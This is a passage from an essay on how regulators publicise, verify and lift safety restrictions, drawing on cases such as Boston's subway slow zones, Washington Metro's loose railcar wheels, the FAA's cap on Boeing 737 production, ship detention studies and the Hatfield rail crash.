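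Edwin Foulke, who ran OSHA before the policy began, doubted the effect would last. He also objected, in Safety+Health's *Regulation by Shaming*, that a workplace with many small violations gets no press release, although it may have worse problems than one with a single large fine. The American Economic Association adds that unions and local newspapers have weakened, which could reduce the effect today. Social media might replace some of the lost coverage, but Johnson left that to future research.

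The study is about fines, so it can't show that publicity makes a restricted operator repair its system sooner. That operator already has a strong reason to hurry. Publicity is more likely to influence owners of similar systems, who may check their own engines or pipes before an inspector does. To have that effect, the notice has to name the operator and describe the failure in words that the operator's neighbours and workers understand. It can leave out the engineering detail that regulators have the best reasons to withhold.

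### What to hold back, and for how long

Some details are dangerous to publish. An attacker could follow a description of an open route into a rig's control system or of a way around an AI model's safeguards.

The security argument is weaker for dams. The US Army Corps of Engineers used to keep condition ratings out of its national inventory because of fears of terrorism after September 2001. It later published ratings for more than a quarter of the 92,000 dams listed, but federal agencies and states can still keep theirs secret, according to the Associated Press' *AP analysis finds growing number of poor, high-hazard dams*. After damage to the Oroville dam's spillways forced nearly 190,000 people to evacuate in 2017, California instead released the condition, hazard class and restriction status of 1,249 dams that September, as YubaNet (2017) reported. An entry such as "Poor, seismic" is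 useful to people downstream but of little use to an attacker, and publishing it does not make an earthquake more likely.

A regulator should therefore withhold only the details that would help someone do harm, and show where it has left them out, as Havtil does. It should also set a date to reconsider publishing them, because a security flaw is usually safe to describe once the operator has fixed it.

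Trade secrets are easier to protect, and the British Act has a workable procedure for them. The recipient of a notice has 14 days to claim that an entry in the register would reveal a secret. The authority then drafts an entry without the secret, and the recipient has another 14 days to appeal to a minister. Until the matter is settled, the register contains only the recipient's name and address, the place and the relevant law. The final entry must state that the authority has withheld information.

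The temporary entry should also include the limit. For example, saying that nobody may use a pesticide indoors does not reveal its recipe. The Act sets no deadline for the minister's decision, so a company with a weak claim could still gain a lot of time.

An early finding can also be wrong, and people may remember the accusation longer than the correction. Britain therefore waits for the appeal before registering a notice, and never registers one that the appeal cancels. This protects the operator's reputation but leaves the public uninformed during the weeks when the danger may be greatest. It would be better to publish at once, mark the entry as under appeal, and announce any cancellation just as prominently. A mistaken notice would still do the operator some harm, but the regulator has already judged its evidence good enough to restrict the operator's business, and the restriction will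 often cost the operator more than the bad publicity.

The argument that publicity discourages candour is the hardest to test, since nobody can count the defects that operators don't report. It is fairly strong for small faults that operators report voluntarily, because they will probably report fewer if each one becomes a news story. It is much weaker for defects serious enough to justify a restriction, because the law should require operators to report those anyway. The regulator can publish the finding and the restriction while keeping interview notes and voluntary reports confidential. If the operator found the defect itself, the regulator can also give it credit in the notice.

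All of this points to publishing in two steps, with a short notice at once and the full report after the repair. For the damaged gas pipeline in the earlier example, the notice could read:

> From 6 pm on 5 March, the operator may run the gas line between Ashby and Milltown at no more than 800 psi, down from 1,000. An inspection found corrosion at mile 41. The limit will end when the operator has replaced the corroded section and the line has passed a pressure test. The operator has ten days to appeal, and the limit applies in the meantime. If you smell gas, leave the area and call the emergency number. We will update this notice within seven days of any change, and by 5 June at the latest.

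The regulator would post this the same day and send it to everyone who lives along the route. The location of the corrosion is perhaps the only detail that would help a saboteur much, and the regulator could leave it out if it had a specific reason to worry.

The second step, publishing the full report, needs a deadline because repairs can take many years. The repair at Lake Wohlford is still unfinished after almost 16 years. If publication had to wait for the repair, an owner could keep the report secret by not finishing the work. A one-year limit would prevent that, with an exception for any passage that the regulator can show, in writing, is still dangerous to publish.

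## Checking the repair and lifting the restriction

The regulator that restricted a system must also decide when the operator may run it normally again. This process starts with finding the cause of the defect and ends with closing the order. A weak check at any step can produce a false pass, where the repair looks finished but the defect or its cause remains.

### From the cause to the closing letter

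| Step | Evidence that is good enough | What a false pass looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Find the cause | It explains every known case, and why earlier checks missed them | "Employee error", followed by retraining |
| Approve the plan | Each action has a date, a person responsible and a result to measure | New procedures, with no way to tell whether they work |
| Repair | A record for every part, showing who did what and when | A closed work order for a part that nobody looked at again |
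| Test | Results under the loads of normal service | A test too short or too gentle to bring out the defect |
| Verify independently | An outsider examines the parts or the raw data | An outsider reads the operator's summary |
| Return in stages | Each stage is long enough for the defect to reappear | No failures in a stage too small to expect any |
| Watch for recurrence | Checks come more often than the defect takes to become dangerous | Fewer defects, because of fewer inspections |
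| Close | A letter stating what the operator did and what it must keep doing | Closure because all the documents have arrived |

A regulator should be suspicious of any explanation that only blames a person. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) audited Boeing's 737 production in early 2024, it also reviewed the causes Boeing had given for its violations over the previous three years. The most common was that employees lacked proficiency or had not followed the process, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *New Details of Boeing’s Safety Failures and Pressure to Prioritize Profits* (2024). Although that may have been true each time, a company that keeps finding the same cause either hasn't found the underlying problem or hasn't acted on it.

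A good plan also includes a way for the operator to check that its repairs have worked. According to the FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the agency required Boeing's corrective action plan to include the results of completed actions and a description of how Boeing would monitor them so that the changes lasted.

The operator can run its own tests, but someone else should check the result. In some of its operations in Washington State and Utah, Boeing let employees inspect their own work, and the FAA acknowledged to the Senate investigators that this appeared to be a conflict of interest. The amount of warning also matters. The FAA typically tells Boeing about a routine audit one or two weeks ahead, but gave only about 48 hours' notice of the 2024 audit. An operator could tidy a parts store in two weeks but could not retrain its staff, so short notice helps most with problems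 that can be hidden quickly.

### Boston's missing records

The Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority (MBTA), which runs Boston's subway, already had many federal findings to address when it slowed its trains in March 2023. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA) had examined the subway from 14 April to 30 June 2022 and published the results in its *Safety Management Inspection* (2022). In testimony to the Senate, Fernandez (2022) of the FTA counted 24 findings, 20 about the MBTA and 4 about the state's Department of Public Utilities, the regulator responsible for overseeing it. The department, which had to verify the MBTA's repairs, was therefore under orders to improve its own work.

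In February 2023 the MBTA began posting its speed restrictions on a public dashboard. At the time, the restrictions covered 8.7 miles, or 6.5% of the system, according to Trains' *MBTA imposes systemwide speed restriction on rail transit network* (2023).

On 6 March, inspectors from the state regulator visited part of the Red Line. They asked what the MBTA had done about defects found in recent track geometry tests, in which a contractor measures the spacing, level and alignment of the rails. The next day the regulator demanded a daily report of urgent defects and their repairs. The MBTA found that it could not comply, according to Streetsblog Mass' *How Red Line Track Defects Prompted Last Week’s Systemwide Slowdown* (2023). On 9 March the MBTA limited every subway and light rail line to between 10 and 25 mph.

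On 9 March the MBTA could no longer show which parts of the track were safe, though the track may have been no worse than a week earlier. It sent out its own crews and six teams of consulting engineers to inspect it. According to an internal investigation, MBTA (2023), the agency lifted the general limit on the Red, Orange and Blue lines on 10 March, once engineers had verified the track conditions, but kept restrictions on 31.9% of the track. It lifted the limit on the Mattapan line on 15 March, with 22% still restricted, and on the Green Line on 20 March, with 17% still restricted.

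These figures are not strictly comparable with the 6.5% on the dashboard in February, which covered the whole system. Some of the restricted track was also waiting for a check and might have been sound. Even so, the difference shows that the dashboard, which listed only restrictions the MBTA had imposed, could not include defects that nobody had followed up.

The MBTA could lift the remaining restrictions section by section, as staff repaired each defect or showed that it wasn't there. By mid-March, MBTA staff had reinspected 48% of the problem areas and outside crews had reviewed 74% of the defects, according to WBUR's *Slow zones to continue on MBTA, including Green Line speed restrictions* (2023).

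Some of the reported defects were false alarms. The contractors' software was designed for freight railways with long, gentle curves, so it flagged tight curves in Boston that met the MBTA's standards. Staff called these alarms "ghosts". The false alarms wasted inspectors' time and probably made it easier to assume that a real defect was another ghost.

The internal investigation found little or no follow-up to the geometry tests of August 2022, and many of the same items reappeared in February. It concluded that the probable cause was the lack of a documented process. Track engineers passed the results to each line's supervisors, who handled them in different ways, and nobody reported back on whether defects had been fixed. Experienced staff had taught newcomers the procedure by word of mouth, but many of them were retiring. Contractors also took up to 30 days to send a cleaned-up report,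 so an urgent defect could wait a month if staff ignored the preliminary report.

The MBTA published a written procedure on 16 June 2023 and also set up a longer chain of approval for lifting a restriction. The line's supervisors, the track engineers and their managers review the repair, then send a recommendation, with data, to three senior officials. This makes it harder for one careless supervisor to return trains to full speed, but the review isn't independent because everyone in the chain works for the MBTA. One person interviewed in the investigation suggested adding a third-party check, at least until the contractors' data were 90% accurate.

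Publishing a procedure is also weak evidence that people follow it. In September, WBUR (2023) reported on a review by an outside engineer whom the state had hired in March. He found gaps in the records of whether staff had verified defects, and cases where nobody had checked an earlier defect at the next inspection. A good check of the new procedure would be to count how many defects from one round of geometry tests remain in the next. The heavy rail lines are tested only twice a year, so the first result would take at least six months.

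The wider federal programme also moved slowly. The MBTA's *FTA Safety Management Inspection Response* records that the FTA extended the deadlines for 14 actions in May 2023, so that the MBTA could respond to a more urgent letter, and for another 45 in November. Extending a deadline is reasonable if an interim measure, such as a speed limit, covers the risk, but otherwise it prolongs the danger.

### Washington's loose wheels

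Washington's 7000-series trains were restricted after one derailed on the Blue Line on 12 October 2021. The wheels of these trains are pressed tightly onto their axles, and on one axle they had moved outwards. Five days after the derailment, the Washington Metrorail Safety Commission (WMSC), which regulates the system, ordered all 748 cars in the series, about 60% of the fleet, out of passenger service.

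The transit authority, WMATA, inspected all 748 cars by 26 October and found 20 more faulty wheel and axle assemblies. *Passenger Railcar Wheelset Alert*, from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, warned that nobody had yet determined how often staff would have to measure the wheels to catch the fault in time. According to Greater Greater Washington's *Unapproved process change grounds Metro’s 7000-series railcars (again)*, some people inside the authority had known about the fault since 2017, and staff had found 52 axles out of tolerance by 2021. WMSC (2024) gives the railcar department's knowledge of safety data as one reason the WMSC's orders were necessary.

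The first plan for returning the cars to service looked careful. WMATA could bring back up to 336 cars and would then pause for 90 days while the new inspections became routine, according to Mass Transit's *WMSC signs off on WMATA’s 7000-series return to service plan* (2021). Staff would measure the distance between each pair of wheels every week instead of every 90 days.

Cars began returning on 17 December. On 29 December WMSC found that some of them did not meet the agreed criteria, and ordered the whole series out of service again. Progressive Railroading reported that at least five of the 40 cars fell short. WMATA had changed the inspection process without WMSC's approval, which a regulator that looked only at the plan would have missed. Only a small part of the fleet was running when WMSC found the problem, which is a good argument for returning cars in stages.

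WMSC then required a revised plan with specific protections to keep any car that failed a safety-critical inspection away from passengers, according to Mass Transit's *WMATA's 7000-series fleet pulled again from service*. In the application for the second return, *Return to Service Plan*, Impastato (2022) reported that four test cars had run more than 8,700 miles with weekly measurements and no failures.

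The test was weak evidence that the wheels would stay in place, because it used only four cars, all of them empty. If 52 axles across the whole fleet went out of tolerance in about four years, the rate was roughly 13 a year. At that rate, four cars would have one bad axle about every 14 years, so the test would almost certainly have found nothing even if the problem hadn't improved.

The same reasoning shows how large a stage has to be. Let *r* be the old rate of failure per car per year, *n* the number of cars in the stage and *t* its length in years. If the repair has done nothing, the stage should produce about *rnt* failures, and the chance of seeing none is roughly

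e<sup>−*rnt*</sup>.

For 336 cars over 90 days, *rnt* is about 1.4, so there would be a 24% chance of seeing no failures even if the repair had not reduced the failure rate. With all 748 cars, *rnt* is 3.2 and the chance falls to 4%. These figures assume that axles fail independently and at a steady rate, which is doubtful for an ageing fleet, but they illustrate the trade-off in choosing the size of a stage. A larger stage gives the regulator better evidence of whether the repair worked, but exposes more passengers if the repair has failed.

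Frequent measurement largely solved this problem in Washington, because staff could find a wheel that was shifting on its axle before it derailed a train. WMATA could then measure the wheels less often as it learned more about how fast they shifted.

| Stage | How often staff measured the wheels |
|---|---|
| Before the derailment | Every 90 days |
| First return, December 2021 | Every week |
| Second return, 2022, starting with eight trains | Every day |
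| Final phase, from April 2023 | Every 15 days for at least 30 days, then every 30 days |
| After refitting the wheels | Extra checks after 20,000 miles, then standard intervals |

According to METRO Magazine, the daily measurements used a digital gauge, and WMATA spent the weeks before the second return training inspectors and rehearsing the process. Mass Transit's *WMATA final phase of 7000 fleet’s Return to Service Plan* (2023) describes the later measurement intervals. WMATA had to report on wheel movement after the first 30 days before it could move to the longer one. The problem had meanwhile turned out to be larger than the early count suggested, and METRO Magazine reported more than 80 affected axles when WMSC approved an intermediate stage.

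All this measuring kept the defect under control. To remove it, WMATA rebuilt the axles on all 748 cars, pressing the wheels on with more force for a tighter fit. On 24 June 2026 it asked WMSC to close the orders, and WMSC closed both on 7 August after further verification, nearly five years after the derailment. By then passengers had been riding in the cars for years. A regulator can ease a restriction long before it closes the case, and it keeps more control by doing so.

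WMSC's closing letter, *Acceptance and Close out of 2021 7000-Series Railcar Orders* (2026), sets a good example by listing what WMATA must keep doing, including training mechanics, measuring with a calibrated gauge and isolating any axle outside the limits. But it gives no date for WMSC to check that WMATA is still doing these things. A date would have helped, because people had known about the loose wheels for four years before the derailment without dealing with them properly.

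### Boeing's production cap

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of a nearly new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts meant to secure the plug were missing. The FAA imposed two restrictions that month, which are useful to compare because both came from this accident.

The next day, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type. Before flying them again, airlines had to inspect the door plugs, their components and fasteners, and correct any problems they found. The FAA announced on 8 January that it had approved a method for doing this, but said a day later that Boeing was revising its instructions after feedback. The FAA then had airlines inspect 40 aircraft and reviewed the data before approving the process for the rest. On 24 January, 18 days after the grounding, it set out how each aircraft could return to service.

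The FAA also capped Boeing's production of the 737 MAX at 38 aircraft a month. Boeing had to fix its quality control before the FAA would raise the cap, and the first increase came after 21 months.

About 35 FAA staff audited Boeing's 737 factory and its fuselage supplier, Spirit AeroSystems, from 8 January to 15 February 2024. They alleged 97 failures to meet requirements at Boeing and 21 at Spirit. The Senate investigators, who obtained the FAA's 116-page letter, describe some of them. In 23 cases, employees had not followed a process or lacked the skill for it. Some work instructions did not name the tool a mechanic needed, and two storage areas had poor control over scrap parts. The FAA gave Boeing 90 days to produce a plan and received it in May.

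Boeing and the FAA agreed on six quality indicators for deciding when Boeing could speed up production, and they reviewed them every month. According to AirInsight, an aviation consultancy, an increase should have been almost a formality once results had stayed in the "green zone" for enough months. FAA inspectors also reviewed the production lines extensively before the agency allowed 42 aircraft a month in October 2025 (Yamat and Funk, 2025).

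| Date | Aircraft a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | The FAA's cap after the accident |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA review of the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | A further FAA review, after Boeing had tested its system at this rate |
| Second half of 2027 | 52 | Boeing's target |

The production increases are small enough that a problem at one rate should show up before the next increase. Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, says they will come in steps of five, about six months apart, according to AviationPros' *FAA Approves Boeing’s Next Max Production Increase, CEO Ortberg Says*. A timetable like this is fine for planning, but the timing of each step should depend on the results at the current rate.

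In May 2026, Boeing's CEO, Ortberg, expected 737 production to reach 47 a month within "the next couple of months", according to Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026). By late October, the company had still not stabilised at that rate and was aiming to do so in 2027, according to CAPA's *Boeing targeting ramp up to 52 737 MAXs per month in 2027*. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* attributes the delay to lagging wing production. Ortberg said the factory's indicators were good, with a 40% improvement in rework in final assembly since the start of 2025.

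The delay may mean that Boeing is building aircraft no faster than its factory can manage, as the FAA would want. Or the review in May may have tested whether Boeing could briefly reach 47 aircraft a month, without showing that it could sustain that rate. The delay is reassuring about safety only if Boeing chose it, and the published figures don't show whether it did.

It is also hard to tell whether a formal cap still exists. Shepardson and Catchpole, for Reuters, reported in October 2025 that the FAA had lifted it. Yamat and Funk described the same decision as raising the limit, and in May 2026 The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing wins FAA approval to ramp up 737 Max production* said Boeing was still capped at 42. In practice, Boeing has gone through an FAA review before each increase. A published order stating the current limit would have avoided the confusion.

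Boeing needs a new assembly line in Everett, Washington, to increase its production rate. Johnsson and Ostrower (2026) report in *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* that by 23 November 2026 the FAA had added the 737 to the factory's production certificate, but Boeing could not deliver aircraft from the line until an audit was finished. The new line is another site for the FAA to inspect and has its own workforce, so good results at the old factory are only partial evidence about the new line.

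### Parts, measurements and management

These cases involve three kinds of conditions. A repaired part is the easiest to verify. An inspector can see whether a door plug has its bolts, and two inspectors will nearly always agree. The check is quick, but it covers only that part and would not have revealed the problems with training and scrap parts at Boeing's factory.

Requiring a measured result to hold over time covers more possible causes. WMATA's wheel measurements would detect a loosening wheel even if nobody had thought of the cause. But the regulator has to know what to measure and how long to wait, and the operator has to keep measuring properly. The condition should also state what happens after a bad result. If the waiting period doesn't restart, an operator could pass on a long-term average despite a bad final month.

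A judgement that management has improved is the broadest and the hardest to verify, partly because the regulator has to rely on indirect signs. These include surveys, audit results and the amount of rework, and each can improve for the wrong reason. Rework falls when mechanics make fewer mistakes, but also when inspectors report fewer of them. Comparing Boeing's figures with the defects airlines find in new aircraft would help to distinguish the two.

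The restriction also changes the behaviour that the regulator is trying to judge. A company under a cap has less work to rush, and its managers know that the regulator is watching. In May 2024 Boeing surveyed about 2,100 manufacturing staff, and only 47% responded favourably to a statement that schedule pressure did not make their team lower its standards. The rate was then 38 aircraft a month, compared with up to 52 in 2018. If schedule pressure was still a problem at the lower rate, good behaviour at that rate would be a poor predictor of behaviour at a higher one.

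The best reason for a staged return after a failure of management is that it lets the regulator restore some of the production pressure and see whether standards hold. A mechanic who stops work over a missing part when the factory builds 38 aircraft a month may be less willing to do so at 47, and the FAA can find out only by allowing the higher rate.

A year without a serious accident proves little, because such accidents are rare even in badly run companies. A new chief executive can also undo the improvement after the restriction has gone. Restrictions of this kind can last for years, and Wells Fargo spent more than seven under its cap. The regulator can make its judgement of management less vague by agreeing in advance on a few results that good management should produce. These could include the share of known defects that are gone at the next inspection, how often staff stop work over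 a safety concern, and whether managers support them when they do. The regulator will still need to use judgement, because a company can learn to meet any fixed list. Unannounced visits and private interviews with staff are probably the best protection against that.

### When there are too few inspectors

All of these checks need skilled inspectors. The FAA's 2024 audit of Boeing took about 35 of them six weeks. That is up to 210 weeks of work, or about four years for one inspector, and it doesn't include checking any repairs. Later that year, the Transportation Department's inspector general still judged the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production "not effective" and made 16 recommendations, according to FLYING's *DOT Audit*.

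In February 2026 the same inspector general published an audit of how the FAA oversees maintenance at United Airlines. AVweb's *Audit Finds FAA Oversight Gaps At United* reported that a third of the positions in the responsible office were vacant and that turnover was high. Some inspectors did not know they could ask for the airline's safety data. Two inspectors covered more than 2,000 engines, and one of them was due to retire in 2026, according to an article published by the International Federation of Airworthiness. At one engine each per working day, they would need more than four years to look at them all.

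The office coped by doing some inspections remotely. FAA policy requires inspectors to postpone a review that they can't do on site, but some told the auditors that their managers had instructed them to do it virtually instead, as Newsday reported. In 2024, 109 of 273 inspections were virtual, according to *Federal Audit Says FAA Short on Inspectors for United Maintenance Checks*, on the news page of the software company AltexSoft. The auditors read 33 reports of virtual inspections. In nearly half, inspectors had marked at least 50% of the questions "not observable", according to the aviation news site Paddle Your Own Kanoo (2026).

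An inspection like that can easily produce a false pass. If a defect is equally likely to be in any item on a checklist, an inspector who can see only half the items will miss half the defects, however skilled, and the record will still show a completed inspection. The audit shows that the FAA was in a poor position to judge United's maintenance, not that the maintenance was bad.

The audit concerned routine oversight, but a shortage of inspectors is likely to be at least as harmful when a regulator has to lift a restriction. The office put accident and incident investigations first, then surveillance, then certification if there was time. A repaired system could wait a long time for a check because it is not an emergency. The operator will press for a quicker answer, and the regulator may start to see a video call or a folder of documents as sufficient.

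A regulator can reduce this problem by counting its inspectors before it writes the conditions for lifting the restriction. If it can check only 20 repaired trains a week, it should release no more than 20 a week. It can also bring in outside engineers, as the MBTA did, and charge the operator for them. The regulator should choose the engineers and receive their reports directly, because an operator that hires its own verifier can decline to rehire it after an unfavorable report.

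The inspector general made six recommendations, including clearer guidance on when to postpone an inspection and a plan for filling vacancies. The FAA agreed with most of them. New inspectors take years to train, but the FAA could quickly adopt a rule that "not observable" never counts as a pass. An inspector who couldn't see a repair would then have to go back and look at it before the restriction was lifted.

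## What restrictions achieve and what they cost

A restriction clearly lowers the risk while it lasts, since a ship tied up at a berth cannot break up in a storm. Whether it also brings repairs forward, or leads other operators to look after their own systems better, depends on how people behave, and the evidence on that is limited. Most of the good studies concern inspections, fines, press releases or audits, which regulators use far more often than restrictions and can sometimes assign at random.

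### Whether detained ships become safer

Shipping has the most data, because port inspectors board tens of thousands of ships a year and record what they find. *On the effectiveness of port state control inspections* (Cariou, Mejia and Wolff, 2008) uses 4,080 observations from the Swedish Maritime Administration for 1996 to 2001. Based on 874 repeated inspections, it reports that ships had 63% fewer deficiencies at the second inspection than at the first.

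Some of that fall would probably have happened anyway. A long list of deficiencies can mean that a ship is badly kept or that the inspector came in a bad month, and a ship inspected in a bad month will tend to look better next time whatever its owner does. Likewise, a ship inspected in a good month will tend to look worse next time. In a later study of ships in the Indian Ocean region, half the bulk carriers with no deficiencies at one inspection had some at the next. The Swedish sample also includes only ships that came back to Sweden, so it leaves out any bad ship whose owner moved it to laxer ports.

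That later study, *Vessels at risk and the effectiveness of Port State Control inspections* (Mejia, Cariou and Wolff, 2010), covers 42,071 inspections by 18 countries between 2002 and 2009. Among ships inspected at least twice, a ship with faulty safety or fire equipment at one inspection was about 17 percentage points more likely to have such a fault at the next, allowing for its age and type and the year of the inspection. The figures for hull structure and living conditions were almost as high. So ships improve on average after inspections, but many keep the same weakness.

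Management deficiencies did not persist to a statistically significant degree. Mejia and colleagues suggest that they are easier to correct. Inspectors may also detect them less reliably, in which case a bad company would often get a clean result by luck.

Fewer deficiencies are only useful if they lead to fewer accidents. Knapp and Franses (2008), in *Econometric analysis to differentiate effects of various ship safety inspections*, tested this by matching ships that had had an accident with ships of similar type, age and origin that had not, and comparing their inspection records. The initial data covered 183,819 inspections of 25,836 ships, 3,956 of which had had an accident. Inspection was associated with a lower probability of an accident, most strongly in South America, the Indian Ocean and Australia. Detention mostly had no significant effect on that probability.

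This is the closest thing to a direct test of a restriction, and the result is disappointing. But detention may still work, because inspectors detain the worst ships. Suppose that before repairs, detained ships are twice as likely to have an accident as the ships they are matched with, and that repairs halve the risk. Both groups then have the same accident rate, so the study shows no effect even though detention prevented half of the accidents the detained ships would have had. Matching by age and type helps, but it can't account for everything an inspector notices in the engine room.

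Knapp and Franses had met a similar puzzle in *Analysis of the Maritime Inspection Regimes* (2006), where they found that very frequent inspection did not necessarily lower the probability of a casualty and could even be associated with a higher one. This is probably because inspectors keep returning to ships that worry them.

The argument about selection assumes that inspectors detain the ships most likely to have accidents, but they may not. *Shipping inspections, detentions, and incidents* (Heij and Knapp, 2019) found very little correlation between a ship's probability of detention and its probability of a serious incident. One explanation is that inspectors detain ships for many things that don't cause accidents, such as unpaid wages. Another is that detention reduces the riskiest ships' accident risk to the average. The first seems more likely, because deficiencies would recur less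 often if detention were that effective.

A restriction also can't help a ship that nobody inspects. TradeWinds reported that over 70% of the ships in serious incidents in 2020 or 2021 had no port inspection in the same year. Knapp told the newspaper that port authorities generally give too much weight to a ship's flag and previous detentions when choosing which ships to board.

Ship inspections seem to be worth their cost. Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011), in *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, combined records of more than half a million ship arrivals with insurance values. They estimated that a port inspection saved an average of $70,000 to $190,000 in accident costs. The median was only $20,000 to $45,000, so a minority of inspections must account for much of the benefit. Savings were larger for older and bigger ships. These figures cover all inspections,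 not only those that ended in a detention.

Knapp and Franses recommended that port States review how they release ships from detention, and Bijwaard and Knapp (2008), in *Econometric analysis of ship life cycles*, called for more emphasis on following up deficiencies. If inspectors release ships after checking repairs poorly, that could explain why detention has so little measurable effect.

### Whether the threat of detention works

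*Economic Cycles and Regulatory Compliance* (Kokosalakis, Merika and Syriopoulos, 2026) compared freight rates with monthly detentions in Europe and Asia from 2010 to 2021 and found that a larger share of inspections led to detention in strong markets. This happened even though a detained ship loses its owner the most income when freight rates are high. Owners may keep old ships in service and put off maintenance when each day at sea pays well, which would mean that the extra income outweighs the extra risk of detention.

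The study has only 144 monthly observations for each region, and monthly totals can't show what any individual owner did. Some of the series also drift over time, which can make unrelated trends look connected. The study is a reason to doubt that the cost of a detention deters owners much, but it doesn't rule that out.

Most detained ships are detained only once, but this is weak evidence that detention reforms their owners. The Maritime Executive's *Preventable PSC Detentions are Increasing Across the Fleet* reports the pattern from a paper by Survitec, a supplier of marine safety equipment, along with a rise of about 70% in detentions over five years. *The Inspection Iceberg*, by the ship-vetting company RightShip, reports about 77,400 inspections of 32,470 ships in 2025, with 3.6% of inspections ending in detention. At that rate, a ship would have about seven inspections in three years.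 If detention changed nothing and every inspection carried the same 3.6% risk, 89% of the ships detained in that time would still be detained only once.

By the same figures, detained ships lost an average of 5.6 days each, so about 2,800 detentions took up roughly 15,600 days. Spread over all the ships inspected, this is about half a day per ship per year. This slightly overstates the loss, since some ships would have been in port anyway, as AMSA's list for December 2016 showed. Detention does little harm to the industry as a whole because it is short and affects one ship at a time, and charterers can usually hire another.

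### Random inspections in California

Choosing which operators to inspect at random avoids selection bias. California's workplace safety regulator chose some of its inspections at random from a list of eligible workplaces. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Because the regulator had not picked the inspected group for being dangerous, a later difference in injuries between the groups is good evidence of the effect of inspection.

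Levine (2012) testified to Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or the firms' survival. With only 409 pairs, they could have missed a small effect on something as uncommon as a business closing, but they would have detected a large one.

The study measures the combined effect of an inspection and everything that can follow from it, including fines and orders to repair. Restrictions can't explain much of the 9% fall in injuries unless they were common. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that inspectors had stopped dangerous work at two of every hundred workplaces, and that those two had an average number of injuries. Preventing every injury at those two would have lowered the total by only 2%. The rest of the fall would have to come from the other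 98, where work continued.

The finding on costs is even less relevant to restrictions, because a shutdown halts all the output of whatever it stops, while an inspection takes some of a manager's time and a fine takes some money. A regulator can't cite this study to show that stopping a factory does no harm to the business. Restrictions could also have a larger benefit than the study found, because regulators restrict the most dangerous workplaces and the random sample was mostly of more ordinary ones.

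### When the audited firm pays the auditor

Regulators will not restrict a system over a defect that the auditor leaves out of the report. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. An auditor who reported a plant as over the limit could expect to lose the client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment to find out how much this incentive distorted the reports.

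Some plants kept the usual arrangement. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool, and had a second team recheck some of the readings. Auditors under the usual arrangement systematically reported emissions just below the legal standard when the true level was typically higher. Those under the new arrangement reported more truthfully, and far fewer plants passed falsely. The plants under the new arrangement then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a false report to hide it.

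The last result is the most impressive, because the experiment didn't change the plants' equipment or the limits they had to meet. But it changed assignment, pay and rechecking together, so comparing the two groups can't show which mattered most. Pollution is also fairly easy to recheck. A second team can put an instrument in the same chimney, whereas two honest auditors may disagree about whether a company is well managed.

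The experiment by Duflo and colleagues studied audits, not restrictions, but it suggests a problem with rules that impose a restriction automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold. US gas pipeline rules require an immediate pressure cut when the predicted failure pressure is 1.10 times the maximum operating pressure, but not when it is 1.11. If the operator pays the contractor who takes the measurement, a stricter restriction gives both of them more reason to prefer 1.11. A regulator that makes its restrictions stricter should therefore also make its auditors more independent. Otherwise, auditors may report fewer defects even though the number of defects hasn't fallen.

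### Britain's railways after Hatfield

On 17 October 2000 a train derailed at Hatfield, north of London, when a cracked rail broke under it. Four people died. Railtrack, the private company that owned the track, had already planned to replace the rail, but had scheduled the work for months after the accident, according to *Remembering Hatfield* by RSSB, Britain's rail safety body.

Railtrack feared that other rails had the same cracks but did not know which ones. It had contracted out its maintenance and, in doing so, lost much of its knowledge of the track. It imposed emergency speed restrictions at nearly 2,000 sites until staff could check and repair the rails, according to Railway 200's *Railtrack errors to the Network Rail era*. In mid-December, trains from London to Glasgow were still taking eight and three-quarter hours. Sir Alistair Morton, chairman of the Strategic Rail Authority,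 called the episode "a collective nervous breakdown".

Replacing the rails took more than two years, and passenger numbers took many years to recover fully. Railtrack collapsed. The train companies also lost money because of a restriction they had not imposed and could not lift. A ruling by the Access Disputes Committee records that one of them, GNER, tried to recover its losses from Railtrack by arguing that the disruption came from network changes, for which its contract allowed compensation.

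Some passengers must have driven instead. Railway Gazette warned at the time that the restrictions would send customers back to the roads, where more than twice as many people died on an average day as had died at Hatfield. It did not estimate the size of the shift, but even a small one would matter. More than eight road deaths a day is at least 2,900 a year, so a rise of a tenth of a percent would mean about three more deaths a year. Derailments caused by broken rails killed fewer than two people a year on average from the Hither Green accident of 1967 to Hatfield, including both accidents. Hither Green killed 49 people, and such derailments killed two more before Hatfield.

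On those numbers, the restrictions would have caused more deaths than they prevented if they had increased road deaths by even a tenth of a percent over a full year and prevented only the usual number of rail deaths. But Railtrack had good reason to think the risk was higher than usual. Engineers were finding the cracks in rails of various ages and steels, including some in service for less than a year, and a single high-speed derailment can kill dozens of people. So the restrictions may have saved lives overall, but without an estimate of how many passengers switched to cars, nobody can be very confident either way.

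Railway 200 calls the response disproportionate, which seems fair for the winter as a whole but less fair for the first few days. When an operator no longer knows which rails are safe, slowing the trains is about the only sensible thing to do, as Boston's transit agency found in 2023. Railtrack also had to check a national network, not just one city's. Most of the disruption came from not knowing where the cracks were, and proper records before the accident would have prevented far more of it than a braver decision afterwards.

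### Japan's idle reactors

After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, all of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, including those with no known defect. Power companies burned more fossil fuel instead, and electricity became more expensive.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that higher prices led people to use less energy. More people died in very cold weather, as one would expect if they were heating their homes less. Their estimates suggest that the decision to stop nuclear production killed more people in this way than the accident itself did.

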